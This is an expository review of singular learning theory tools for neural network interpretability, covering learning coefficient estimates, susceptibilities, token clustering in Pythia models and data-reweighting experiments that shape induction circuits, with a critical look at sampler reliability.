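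In 2024 Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient through the training of small transformers and used it to help identify stages of learning. They found five stages in a two-layer network of the same kind as the small language model described earlier. The network first learned which token tends to follow which, then learned longer and interrupted sequences of tokens, then formed heads that attend to the previous token, then formed induction heads, and finally converged.

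A coefficient for the whole network doesn't show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used SGLD to vary the weights of one attention head at a time while keeping the rest fixed. They did this for every head of the two-layer network throughout training. The heads' curves started out alike and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the curves by shape into groups that matched the types Wang and colleagues had assigned from the heads' behaviour, such as induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams (common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps), while heads with lower coefficients carried out simple procedures such as induction or matching brackets.

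They also varied the text on which they measured the loss. The two induction heads ended training with nearly identical coefficients on general text, but on computer code one head's coefficient was clearly higher, which suggested that this head had specialised in code. To check, Wang and colleagues removed each head and looked at the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient, these passages contained more punctuation and special characters. They had used the coefficient to find a difference that they could confirm by other means, which is better evidence than a curve that changes shape when something is known to happen.

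In the largest tests so far, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, 2025) estimated the coefficient for models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. They reasoned that a solution with more room around it should survive coarser rounding. If a grid of weight values must have at least one point in the low-loss region, each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. So they rounded each saved copy more and more coarsely until its loss had risen by 0.5. Over a long stretch of training, the coarsest tolerable rounding was linearly related to the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98).

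This is a useful check because nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, and rounding involves no sampling. But both quantities rise during training, and any two quantities that do so will correlate strongly across a series of saved copies. The fits also leave out some of the copies. Comparing models of the same size at the same stage of training would be a harder test.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the method to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to networks that learn to satisfy physical equations. The largest model mentioned in Ji and colleagues' review of the coefficient and related methods is a nine-billion-weight reward model, which scores other models' answers.

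### How far the estimates can be trusted

In Lau and colleagues' experience, the step size η matters more than any other setting. If it is too small, the samples don't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, approximating smooth movement with discrete jumps introduces errors, and the estimate becomes too high or the run diverges. They recommend checking a fraction of the steps with an acceptance test from exact sampling methods, and adjusting η until the average acceptance probability is between 0.9 and 0.95.

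Proofs that SGLD samples from the right distribution assume that the gradient doesn't grow too fast with distance from the minimum. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that deep linear networks break this assumption, because the loss of a network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M. For example, if the loss is w⁴, the gradient is 4w³. From w = 10, a step of 0.01 times the gradient overshoots to −30, and the next step goes to 1,050. The estimator's good results on these networks therefore lack a theoretical explanation, which Hitchcock and Hoogland list as an open problem.

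They compared five samplers on linear networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but at the sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant share of its runs diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients, worked over a wider range. Its failures were also easy to detect, even without knowing the true value, because its estimates rose far above the theoretical maximum of d/2 when the step size was too large. Urdshals and colleagues used this version on Pythia, but they name sensitivity to the settings and a likely gap between estimated and true values as the main limitations of their work.

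Linear networks may be an easy test, however. Ji and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, which had to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They ran SGLD on the whole model and on five of its components at four points in training, using the localisation strength and temperature of the standard software. After 160 steps, a typical weight had moved by three to seven times the typical size of the weights in its matrix. No run stayed in the region where the model's predictions were roughly intact.

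At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative at each setting tested. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* notes that the estimate must be positive at a true minimum, so a negative value means the samples had lower loss than the trained weights. Pythia had learned general text and was mediocre at bracket puzzles, and the gradient steps were training it on them. In one run, the full model's loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81.

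When an estimate is negative, Lau and colleagues advise taking smaller steps or fewer of them, or pulling harder towards w*. Smaller steps alone don't keep the weights close, because random movement grows with the square root of the step size times the number of steps. Lau and colleagues' own 50,000 steps at η = 0.00000002 allow each weight to drift by about 0.03, not much less than the 0.04 that Ji and colleagues' 160 larger steps allow. A drift of 0.03 was harmless in the linear networks, where most weights were around 1 in size, but typical weights in Pythia-1B are closer to 0.01.

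A stronger pull toward the trained weights causes the problem described above. Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping the weights within 5 per cent of their typical size would require a γ of about 700,000, compared with 100 in the standard settings. At that strength, the gradient has almost no influence and the samples are independent noise.

They therefore gave up on SGLD for their main measurements. They added random noise to one component at a time, discarded any sample that changed the model's predictions by more than a set limit, and calculated the curvature for each of the 144 components at 154 points in training. Within that limit, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. For the median component, noise a tenth of the typical weight size raised the loss by an amount within 1 per cent of the prediction from curvature alone. Corrections beyond curvature changed the estimated coefficient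 by about 0.03 per cent. The cross-shaped geometry that distinguishes singular learning theory from older measures of flatness was therefore almost undetectable at this scale. Many directions had nearly zero curvature, but those can also be found with a Hessian.

The count of directions had no natural stopping point either. Curvatures in Pythia-1B form a continuum, so each tenfold increase in nβ/γ between 10,000 and a million raised the count about fourfold. If the curvatures had fallen into two groups, large and negligible, the estimate would have levelled off once it had counted the large ones. A coefficient reported without its settings is therefore close to meaningless for this model. The estimates also depend on how the weights are scaled, although the theoretical coefficient does not. When Ji and colleagues scaled the noise to the size of each weight matrix, the ranking of components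 by estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the damage from removing them. With noise of one fixed size throughout, the correlation was 0.86. On bracketed passages from ordinary text, the two correlations were 0.16 and 0.56.

These results come from one model and one artificial task, and mostly from changing one component at a time, so they don't settle what happens when all of a network's weights move together. Defenders of the estimator also don't rely on its exact values. Wang and colleagues claim only that a head with a higher estimate probably has a higher coefficient. Ji and colleagues' SGLD runs give this some support. Averaging over only the later samples nearly doubled the estimates but hardly changed the ranking of the components (correlation 0.994). However, when the samples have left the region where the model works, even a stable ranking may reflect how components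 fail under heavy damage rather than their coefficients.

Finally, a single number discards most of the information in the samples. Wang and colleagues' two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text but had learned different things. A single number can also hide changes during training. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues had used interventions, without any geometry, to identify 26 components that carry out the bracket task. As training went on, changes in the count of constrained directions tracked changes in a component's importance fairly well outside this circuit, with a correlation of 0.47, but hardly at all within it, at 0.09. They explain that the circuit's components grew more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, which the count does not measure. Researchers can preserve more of the information by keeping the individual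 samples and calculating how the loss on particular text varies together with the loss from changing a particular component. This calculation is the basis of susceptibilities.

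## Susceptibilities: which components respond to which data

Baker and colleagues designed such a calculation in April 2025 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2026. They call an attention head's response to a slight change in the mixture of text its susceptibility, after the physics term for how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field.

Baker and colleagues measure this response for every mixture using the same random samples of weights around the trained ones. This avoids retraining the model on each new mixture, which would take a lot of compute.

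### From a change in the data to a covariance

Let L(w) be the loss on the usual data at weights w, and let L′(w) be the loss on the added text, such as code. If the added text makes up a share h of the new mixture, the loss becomes (1 − h)L + hL′ = L + hD, where D = L′ − L.

The localised posterior contains the factor exp(−nβL(w)). Adding hD to the loss therefore multiplies the probability of each weight setting by exp(−nβhD(w)), apart from a rescaling that keeps the total probability at 1. This shifts probability from settings that do badly on code to settings that do well on it.

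Now let φ(w) be any quantity that a researcher can measure at a given weight setting, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the original posterior. For small h the extra factor is about 1 − nβhD(w), so the average after the change is

(⟨φ⟩ − nβh⟨φD⟩) / (1 − nβh⟨D⟩) ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φD⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨D⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and D, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility χ as the change in ⟨φ⟩ per unit of h, divided by nβ:

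χ = −Cov(φ, D)

Both averages on the right come from the unshifted posterior. A researcher can therefore draw one set of samples around the trained model, record φ and the loss on many kinds of text at each sample, and calculate the response to each kind.

The formula gives the response of the posterior, which may differ from the response of a retrained network. *Patterning*, which uses susceptibilities to choose training data, assumes that ordinary training finds solutions the posterior favours. The formula also uses the loss over all possible data, whereas researchers have only a finite data set. Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* that estimates from finite data converge to the right value as the data set grows, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that the weight samples are accurate.

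### The same calculation in a magnet

Physicists have long used this identity to predict how a system will respond to a weak push from how it fluctuates without one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) calls it the static fluctuation–response relation and notes that people often loosely call it the fluctuation–dissipation theorem.

*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates the idea with a simulated magnet, a 20 by 20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. Elliott and Murfet removed all but one spin from a column down the middle, leaving a wall with a small gap. They then measured how a single spin in the left half varied together with the total spin of each half, using 20,000 random samples at each temperature.

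At an intermediate temperature, the covariance with the left half was more than 25 times the covariance with the right half. A weak magnetic field applied to that one spin would therefore affect its own half more than 25 times as strongly as the other half. Near the critical temperature, where spins influence each other across the whole grid, the ratio fell towards 1 and the wall became almost undetectable.

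In a second simulation they divided the grid into three regions. A wall separated two of the regions from each other, but both were open to the third. They placed two probe spins in each region and calculated the covariance of each probe with each region's total. Every probe had its highest covariance, between about 25 and 41, with its own region. The covariances were 0 to 1 between the two regions separated by the wall, and about 11 to 16 between either of them and the third region. The covariances therefore reflect the layout of the grid. For a neural network, components replace the regions and tokens replace the probe spins.

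The spins of a warm magnet fluctuate on their own, but the weights of a trained network stay fixed after training. The researcher has to generate the fluctuations, setting their temperature with β and their range with γ. The vanishing wall shows that these choices can determine whether a real structure is visible.

### The measurement on one head

The quantity φ could be anything that depends on the weights. For a component C, Baker and colleagues chose the rise in the usual loss when only that component's weights have moved:

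φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*)[L(w) − L(w*)]

Here u stands for all the weights outside the component and u* for their trained values. The symbol δ restricts the average to weight settings where u equals u*. In practice, SGLD varies one head's weights and holds all the others fixed, so each head needs its own samples. Multiplying the average of φ_C by nβ gives the head's estimated learning coefficient, which Wang and colleagues had tracked through training. A susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which that coefficient changes as the data shift.

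The same formula works for a single token. If ℓ is the loss on a token y that follows a text x, the per-token susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L)

Averaging the per-token response over a data set gives the response to that data set. Baker and colleagues checked this with mixtures containing only 10 per cent new data, to keep the trained weights close to a minimum of the new loss. At that proportion, the average over tokens should be ten times the response to the mixture. Across all heads and data sets, the fitted ratio was 9.8 and the correlation was 0.96.

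If weight changes in a head that raise the overall loss also tend to make a certain token less probable, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues call this expression, because the head appears to help predict the token. A positive susceptibility means that changes that raise the overall loss tend to make the token more probable. They call this suppression, because the intact head appears to lower the token's probability, perhaps by favouring another token.

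### Six samples worked by hand

The table shows invented results for two heads. Each row is one random sample of head A's weights and a separate one of head B's. The numbers are the rise in loss above the trained model's, in hundredths, on the usual text, on code and on legal documents.

| Sample | Head A: usual | Head A: code | Head A: legal | Head B: usual | Head B: code | Head B: legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
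| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

For head A and code, φ is the "usual" column, and the gap D is the code column minus the usual column: 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4. φ averages 3 and D averages 2. Their products are 0, 2, 2, 8, 16 and 20, which average 8. The covariance is therefore 8 − 3 × 2 = 2, and the susceptibility is −2, in units of 0.0001.

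The other three combinations work the same way:

| | Code | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | −2 | +1 |
| Head B | +1 | −1 |

Head A expresses code and head B expresses legal text, even though perturbing either head raises the usual loss by the same average amount and so the two have the same learning coefficient.

The six samples also allow a check of the derivation. With nβ = 30 and 10 per cent code in the mixture, the formula predicts that head A's average rise in loss will fall by 30 × 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.0006. Multiplying the probability of each sample by exp(−3D) and averaging again lowers the average from 0.0300 to 0.0294, as predicted.

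### The experiment on the small transformer

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the small language model described at the beginning. To shift the data, they used thirteen parts of the Pile, including code, patents, court opinions, scientific papers, mathematics problems, Wikipedia articles and corporate emails, as well as a second collection of code. They set nβ to 30 and γ to 300.

They drew 20,000 tokens from each data set and estimated every head's response to each token. Each layer gives a response matrix with one row per token and one column per head. They then looked for internal structure in the patterns of these matrices, an approach they call structural inference.

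They rescaled each column to the same mean and spread, then applied principal component analysis, which breaks a table into a few patterns ordered by how much of the variation each explains. Each pattern has a score for each token and a loading for each head.

| Pattern | Share of variation, first layer | Share, second layer | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated pairs and closing brackets from word starts and spaces |
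| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | The induction circuit from the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets from other tokens, less clearly |

All the heads in a layer share the first pattern almost equally, and Baker and colleagues take it as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

The second pattern separates the induction circuit from the other heads, with positive loadings on the circuit's five heads and negative loadings on the rest. The circuit's two induction heads share the second layer with six multigram heads, which Wang and colleagues had named after finding that removing each one mainly hurt predictions of multigrams. In this pattern, the induction circuit tends to express repeated pairs of tokens while the other heads suppress them, and the reverse holds for word endings.

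Five heads have positive loadings in the third pattern. Wang and colleagues had linked three of them to closing brackets, also by removing the heads. Baker and colleagues find the role of a fourth unclear, and regard this match as weaker than the one for the induction circuit.

A layer of eight heads can split into two groups in 127 ways. If every split were equally likely, a match with the known circuit in both layers would occur by chance in about one in 16,000 networks. Baker and colleagues found the match in all four of their networks. The result does not depend on a head's position, because the positions of the induction heads varied across the networks. One network had a single induction head, the first in its layer, and another had two, the second and the fourth.

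They also repeated the analysis with the responses to whole data sets at 29 points in training. Three patterns explained 98 per cent of the variation. The second had strong negative loadings on the six multigram heads, and the third had strong negative loadings on the two induction heads, so the division of the second layer reappeared. The first-layer heads did not fit this division as neatly. One head of the circuit had a strong positive loading in the second pattern, and another had one in the third. The analysis did not recover the five-head circuit as a unit.

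A component's response to a token depends on the context as well as the token itself. In the first head of the first layer, responses to the token "to" in scientific papers form two clusters, positive when it is an ordinary English word and negative when it is part of a typesetting command for an arrow. In one of the induction heads, responses to a slash in online technology discussions are positive in web addresses and negative in phrases of the "either/or" type.

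The size of a response is harder to compare between data sets because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a data set far from the usual mixture naturally produces larger responses than one close to it. Web pages make up about 18 per cent of the Pile, and all the heads responded weakly to them. For one head, the positive responses to individual web tokens added up to 128,026 and the negative ones to −130,095, so they nearly cancelled.

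### How much the choice of heads supplied

Part of this structure comes from the researchers' choice to make each column of the response matrix a head. The analysis can group heads, but it can't find a mechanism that occupies half a head. The simulated magnet has a similar limitation, because Elliott and Murfet drew its regions along walls they had built.

That choice did not produce the sorting. The eight heads of a layer have the same design and receive the same input, so before training they differ only in their random starting weights. Any reliable difference in what they respond to must have developed during training. A useful control would repeat the analysis with random sets of weights, each the size of a head but spread across all the heads in the layer. If those sets produced equally clear groups, heads would not be special units.

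Measuring one component at a time can also miss work that several components share. Ji and colleagues found that the eight first-layer heads in Pythia-1B compensate for each other, so removing all eight together does far more damage than the total from removing each one separately. They summed the curvature of the loss for the eight heads at each point in training. Changes in this sum had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed damage from single removals, but only 0.03 with changes in the damage from removing all eight together. They measured curvature, not susceptibilities, but any quantity that holds the other heads at their trained values could miss shared work in the same way.

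The choice of readout may also have contributed to the first pattern, which explains 95 to 99 per cent of the variation. The worked example took the averages in the covariance from the same samples. Baker and colleagues' estimator takes ⟨φD⟩ and ⟨φ⟩ from samples that move only the head, but takes ⟨D⟩ from a separate set that moves all the weights. This follows from the definition, because δ restricts only the averages that contain φ. Every head's response therefore includes the same whole-network ⟨D⟩, multiplied by that head's ⟨φ⟩.

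Suppose that in the example, moving all the weights produces an average gap of 10 for code and 4 for legal text. Head A's response to code becomes −8 + 3 × 10 = 22, and its response to legal text becomes 4 + 3 × 4 = 16. Head B's responses become 34 and 8. The shared term gives both heads a higher response to code than to legal text, although their own samples gave opposite orders.

A term like this could explain much of the first pattern. Word endings, repeated pairs and closing brackets are usually easy to predict, so disturbing the whole network may raise the loss on them more than on hard tokens such as the start of a new word. But Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the trained model's loss on it. Calculating all the averages from the samples for one head would show how much of the pattern remains without the term. The shared term is less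 of a problem for the second pattern, because it can't by itself make the heads differ once each column has the same mean and spread.

The words "expression" and "suppression" need similar care. Repeated pairs have positive scores on the first pattern for every head, so a negative score on the second means only that the induction circuit's response is lower than the common pattern predicts. In patent text, the responses of the multigram heads and one of the induction heads shift in the positive direction on repeated pairs, though the induction head's shift is weaker. Taken alone, a positive shift would mean suppression, yet that induction head is known to predict repeated pairs.

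Comparisons with other measurements also give the words little support. Baker and colleagues tested whether heads with negative susceptibility for a token push its logit up directly through their output weights, and found no consistent relation. For two heads, on code and on mathematics, they also found a negligible correlation between per-token susceptibilities and the rise in loss after removing the head. They take this as evidence that the method captures something new, but noise in the estimates would also produce a low correlation. The patterns across thousands of tokens favour their reading, because they agree with circuits that Wang and colleagues had found by removing heads.

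The data may also have shaped the weight samples only weakly. According to Ji and colleagues' expression for a quadratic loss, the loss constrains a direction more than the pull towards the trained weights does only if its curvature exceeds γ/nβ, which is 10 with Baker and colleagues' settings. Along flatter directions, the samples are close to independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per weight. The covariance formula remains valid there because the pull is part of the localised posterior, but the result depends heavily on a setting the researcher chose. Baker and colleagues name the quality of the sampling as their main limitation and say that the effect of its settings on susceptibilities is not well understood.

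Elliott and Murfet give a mathematical argument for using the component's loss as the readout. If φ has a slope at the trained weights, its response depends mainly on slopes and curvatures, which influence functions, an older method, already measure. The component's loss has no slope at a minimum, so this main contribution disappears and the response reflects finer features of the landscape. They take the structured responses in the small transformer as direct evidence that the loss is not simply quadratic there.

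Their own formula leaves room for a simpler explanation. Take one direction in which the usual loss has curvature λ and the loss on a certain token has curvature b. If both are exactly quadratic and γ is negligible, the susceptibility is

χ = −½(b/λ − 1) / (nβ)²

A token whose loss curves more than average in that direction has a negative susceptibility, and one whose loss curves less has a positive one. Elliott and Murfet set this contribution aside because it averages to zero over the usual data. But the response matrix records a response for each token, and these can vary in a structured way even if they average to zero. So a matrix with clear patterns doesn't by itself rule out a quadratic loss. In the quadratic case, the method finds the tokens whose predictions are unusually sensitive to a head's weights.

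Elliott and Murfet cite more direct support from work on noisy Turing machines, simple model computers whose program is known. When a machine consists of a controller and two subroutines for different kinds of symbol, this division gives parts of its susceptibility matrix a simple form. This tests susceptibilities against a known answer, but in a system far simpler than a language model, and the researchers again specified the components.

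Susceptibilities can be computed without choosing a component. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) always takes φ to be the loss on some data set. When φ is the loss on a single example, the susceptibility measures how giving more weight to another example would change the model's loss on that one. The results then show which data the network treats as related, but not which part of the network is responsible.

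The method can run on larger models, but the cost grows with the number of components. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 on one saved copy of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights and 384 heads. They don't expect principal component analysis alone to find interesting structure in larger models, whose data patterns are more complex. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Murfet and colleagues instead group individual tokens by their responses. *Patterning* tests the second pattern causally by reweighting training examples according to their scores on it, which speeds up or delays the formation of the induction circuit.

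## Grouping tokens by response, and testing the groups in training

Each token in its context has one susceptibility for every component, and these numbers form its response vector. In the small language model, the vector has 16 entries, one for each attention head. Two tokens have similar vectors if giving more weight to either one in the data would have nearly the same effect on each head. Researchers can therefore look for tokens whose vectors lie close together in this 16-dimensional space.

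The hope is that the network predicts neighbouring tokens by the same means. But tokens could also be neighbours for less interesting reasons, for instance because they are the same token or because any kind of damage to the network affects them equally.

### A map of the small model

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) maps these points in two dimensions using UMAP, a standard algorithm designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours from the full space. The paper colours the points by eight kinds of token, including word starts, word endings, numbers, spacing and induction patterns, which are later appearances of an uncommon pair of tokens.

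The map at the end of training, called the rainbow serpent, is long, thin and striped. It is long because one pattern, shared by all the heads, accounts for 95.19 per cent of the variation in the vectors. Tokens with positive susceptibilities across the heads lie at one end, and tokens with negative ones at the other. The direction from the serpent's back to its belly corresponds to the pattern that separates the induction circuit from the other heads. Word endings lie along the back and induction patterns along the belly.

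Wang and colleagues drew the same map for copies of the model saved at training steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. At step 900 the dominant pattern accounted for 98.81 per cent of the variation, and the colours were mostly mixed, but they separated quickly by step 9,000. The body thickened as the induction circuit formed and the induction patterns moved away from the other tokens. A separate cluster of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens grew out of the lower back. Earlier studies of this model had missed this "spacing fin", which Wang and colleagues connect with counting spaces.

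No flat map can preserve all the distances in a 16-dimensional space. UMAP distorts the layout of distant groups and makes the points look evenly dense when they are not. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret only large features and check these against the average 16-number vector for each kind of token. They also chose the eight kinds of token, shown by colour, in advance, so the map can show that the network responds differently to word endings and numbers, but not that these are the categories it uses.

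The best evidence that training produced the stripes is that the same measurement gives little separation on an early copy of the network. Three other networks, with different starting weights and a different order of training data, ended up with similar maps. The serpent's length is weaker evidence, because the whole-network term in every head's susceptibility may produce part of the dominant pattern.

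### Why tokens might group together

Gordon and colleagues attribute the groups to regularities in the text. These can be described with a table that has a column for every possible context and a row for every possible next token, where each cell holds the true probability of that token in that context. Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, splits the table into a sum of simpler tables called modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of contexts with a pattern of next tokens.

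Their example has three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. One is always followed by a capitalised word, one always by a line break, and one by either with equal probability. The table has two modes. The shared mode gives each continuation a probability of 0.5 in every context, and the contrast mode adds or subtracts a correction.

| Context | Capitalised word | Line break |
|---|---|---|
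| Always continues with a capital | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Always continues with a line break | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Continues either way | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

The ambiguous context has no part in the contrast mode. Gordon and colleagues prove that the response vector for a token y after a context x splits up in a similar way:

χ(x, y) = Σ s_αβ(x, y) χ_αβ − χ̄

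The sum runs over pairs of modes, where α gives the context pattern and β gives the token pattern. The propensity s_αβ measures how strongly this context and this token match those patterns, and depends only on the text. The vector χ_αβ holds the components' responses to the pair of modes, so it also depends on the model. Subtracting χ̄ makes the average response zero.

If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar propensities and therefore similar response vectors. If the model has not learned a mode, its response to that mode should be close to zero, and tokens that differ only in that mode will have nearly the same vector.

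The equation is a change of coordinates, so it holds for any network, trained or untrained. It explains clusters only if a few modes dominate for most tokens, which we can't check directly on real text because we don't know the true probabilities. Inferring similar reasons from similar vectors is also risky. Real text has far more modes than a network has components, so very different mixtures of modes can produce the same vector.

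### The 510 clusters of Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues presented their results at the ICML conference in 2026. They worked mainly with Pythia-14M, a language model with about 14 million weights. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile and computed a vector of 32 numbers for each of the 780,000 tokens, with one number for each component. They used UMAP only for illustration and searched for groups in the full 32-dimensional space:

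1. Put all the components on the same scale, then subtract from each token's vector its own average. This removes the pattern common to all components, which would otherwise dominate the distances.
2. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones.
3. Start at a random token and follow the links at random, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 of returning to the start at each step. Rank the tokens by how often such a walk would visit them.
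4. Cut the ranking where the tokens above the cut have the lowest conductance, which is the share of a group's link strength that leads outside it.
5. Keep the group as a cluster unless it has fewer than 20 tokens or includes more than 99 per cent of the tokens the walk reached, which means the walk started inside a dense mass. Set the tokens aside and start again, until fewer than 0.1 per cent remain.

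This procedure found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token. Slashes in fractions, dates and web addresses fall into three different clusters, and asterisks for multiplication are separated from asterisks for emphasis. Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In web page code, the bracket that opens a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag each have their own cluster.

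Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed them. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters and found that in most, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the examples. This is fairly weak evidence, because people who have just read a label tend to notice the examples that fit it. A harder test would be to have judges who have seen only the labels assign new tokens to clusters, with random groups of tokens as a control.

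Many clusters also need little interpretation. Their average entropy, a measure of how varied the tokens in a cluster are, was 1.23, about the same as for two to four equally common tokens. A cluster of mostly opening parentheses is interesting only if opening parentheses in other contexts fall into other clusters.

Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against an established method, sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit, or feature, often responds to one recognisable kind of text. No such features existed for Pythia-14M, so the researchers used features from the larger Pythia-70M. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens in at least 80 per cent of the sampled contexts.

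By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters had a matching feature. Almost all the matching features were active in fewer than 5 per cent of contexts from other clusters, so they weren't features that are always on. But the search covered three layers with 32,768 features each, and a feature that detects any opening parenthesis could match a cluster of opening parentheses in function calls. The matches suggest that the clusters follow regularities that language models represent internally, but they are weaker evidence that the two methods found the same mechanism.

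Gordon and colleagues also removed the loss from the sampling, so the samples were plain random noise around the trained weights. This comparison matters most for weight perturbation.

| | Samples guided by the loss | Plain noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Average entropy of a cluster's tokens | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variation in the dominant pattern | 71% | 87% |

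With plain noise, opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters, and the cluster for opening web tags disappeared. Guided sampling therefore helps distinguish uses of the same token. Plain noise still produced more than half as many clusters as guided sampling, so much of the grouping does not depend on the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

### What happens in larger models

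Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis on five larger Pythia models. Each run took up to five days on 16 to 40 GPUs.

| Weights | Components | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 32 | 510 |
| 31 million | 56 | 358 |
| 70 million | 56 | 254 |
| 160 million | 158 | 311 |
| 410 million | 410 | 241 |
| 1.4 billion | 410 | 249 |

The method found about half as many clusters in the two largest models, and most of those had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Larger models have learned more, so the number of clusters doesn't measure how much a model has learned. Gordon and colleagues suspect that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances become noisier in more dimensions, and that responses to more modes blur the clusters together. They suggest breaking the vectors into overlapping parts, as sparse autoencoders do with activations, instead of assigning each token to one group.

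When Gordon and colleagues linked the same tokens by their response vectors in the larger models, the original 510 clusters still had conductances well below 1, while random sets of tokens had values of about 1. The clusters are therefore not a quirk of one small network, but token identity could still explain them, because commas in lists may well have similar vectors in any competent model.

The samples may be unreliable at this scale. The localisation strength was 300, as in the small language model. This lets weakly constrained weights move by several times the typical size of a weight in Pythia-1B, so many samples in the larger models may have come from networks that no longer worked properly, as happened when Ji and colleagues estimated learning coefficients.

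The study by Ji and colleagues seems to be the nearest thing to an outside check, since most of the work on response vectors comes from one organisation, Timaeus. It also gives a reason for caution about maps that develop over training. Between neighbouring saved copies, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the damage from removing that component. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they used the typical component's damage instead, so most of the apparent match was a trend across the whole model.

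One of their results favours the samplers. Although SGLD moved far from the trained weights, its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with how well a simple readout could recover the distance to the last unmatched bracket from the model's activations. None of their measurements close to the trained weights tracked this. Samples far from the trained weights can apparently contain information about learning, even if they are not from the intended distribution.

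### Changing the data to change the circuit

All the evidence so far is correlational. If the response patterns reflect how training data shape a network, changing the data along one of those patterns should change what the network learns. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet tested this by training new models.

Suppose μ is a list of average measurements on the localised posterior, such as one for each head, and h is a list of the weights on the training data. To first order, and leaving out a constant, a small change in the data gives

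dμ = χ dh

where χ is the matrix of susceptibilities. A researcher who wants a particular change dμ can run the equation backwards with dh = χ⁺ dμ. Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, which picks the smallest change in the data that comes closest to the target. If the target is one of the patterns in the matrix, the answer is to weight each token according to its score on that pattern.

Wang and Murfet chose the pattern that separates the induction circuit from the other heads in the small language model. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models from scratch for 50,000 steps at each setting. They measured the result with a standard score of how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. This score is computed from attention patterns, without perturbing the weights.

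Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a multiplier of 0. With multipliers of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and scored higher. Ordinary training usually produced one induction head and sometimes two, while a multiplier of 4 often produced three. Wang and Murfet also stunted the spacing fin and grew a similar fin for brackets.

The experiment shows that the tokens picked out by the pattern help cause the circuit. It gives less evidence about whether susceptibilities were needed to find them. The tokens were largely repeated pairs, and a circuit for repeated pairs does little to reduce the loss of a model that never trains on predicting them. A simple rule that marks every repeated pair might have worked as well, but none of the four settings tested one.

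### Choosing between two algorithms

The second experiment in *Patterning* is harder to explain away. It trains a small transformer to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. The training data follow a 2025 design by Li and colleagues, which leaves out every wrongly nested string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only checking that the two counts match.

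The omitted strings show which algorithm a network has learned. A network that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while a network that counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

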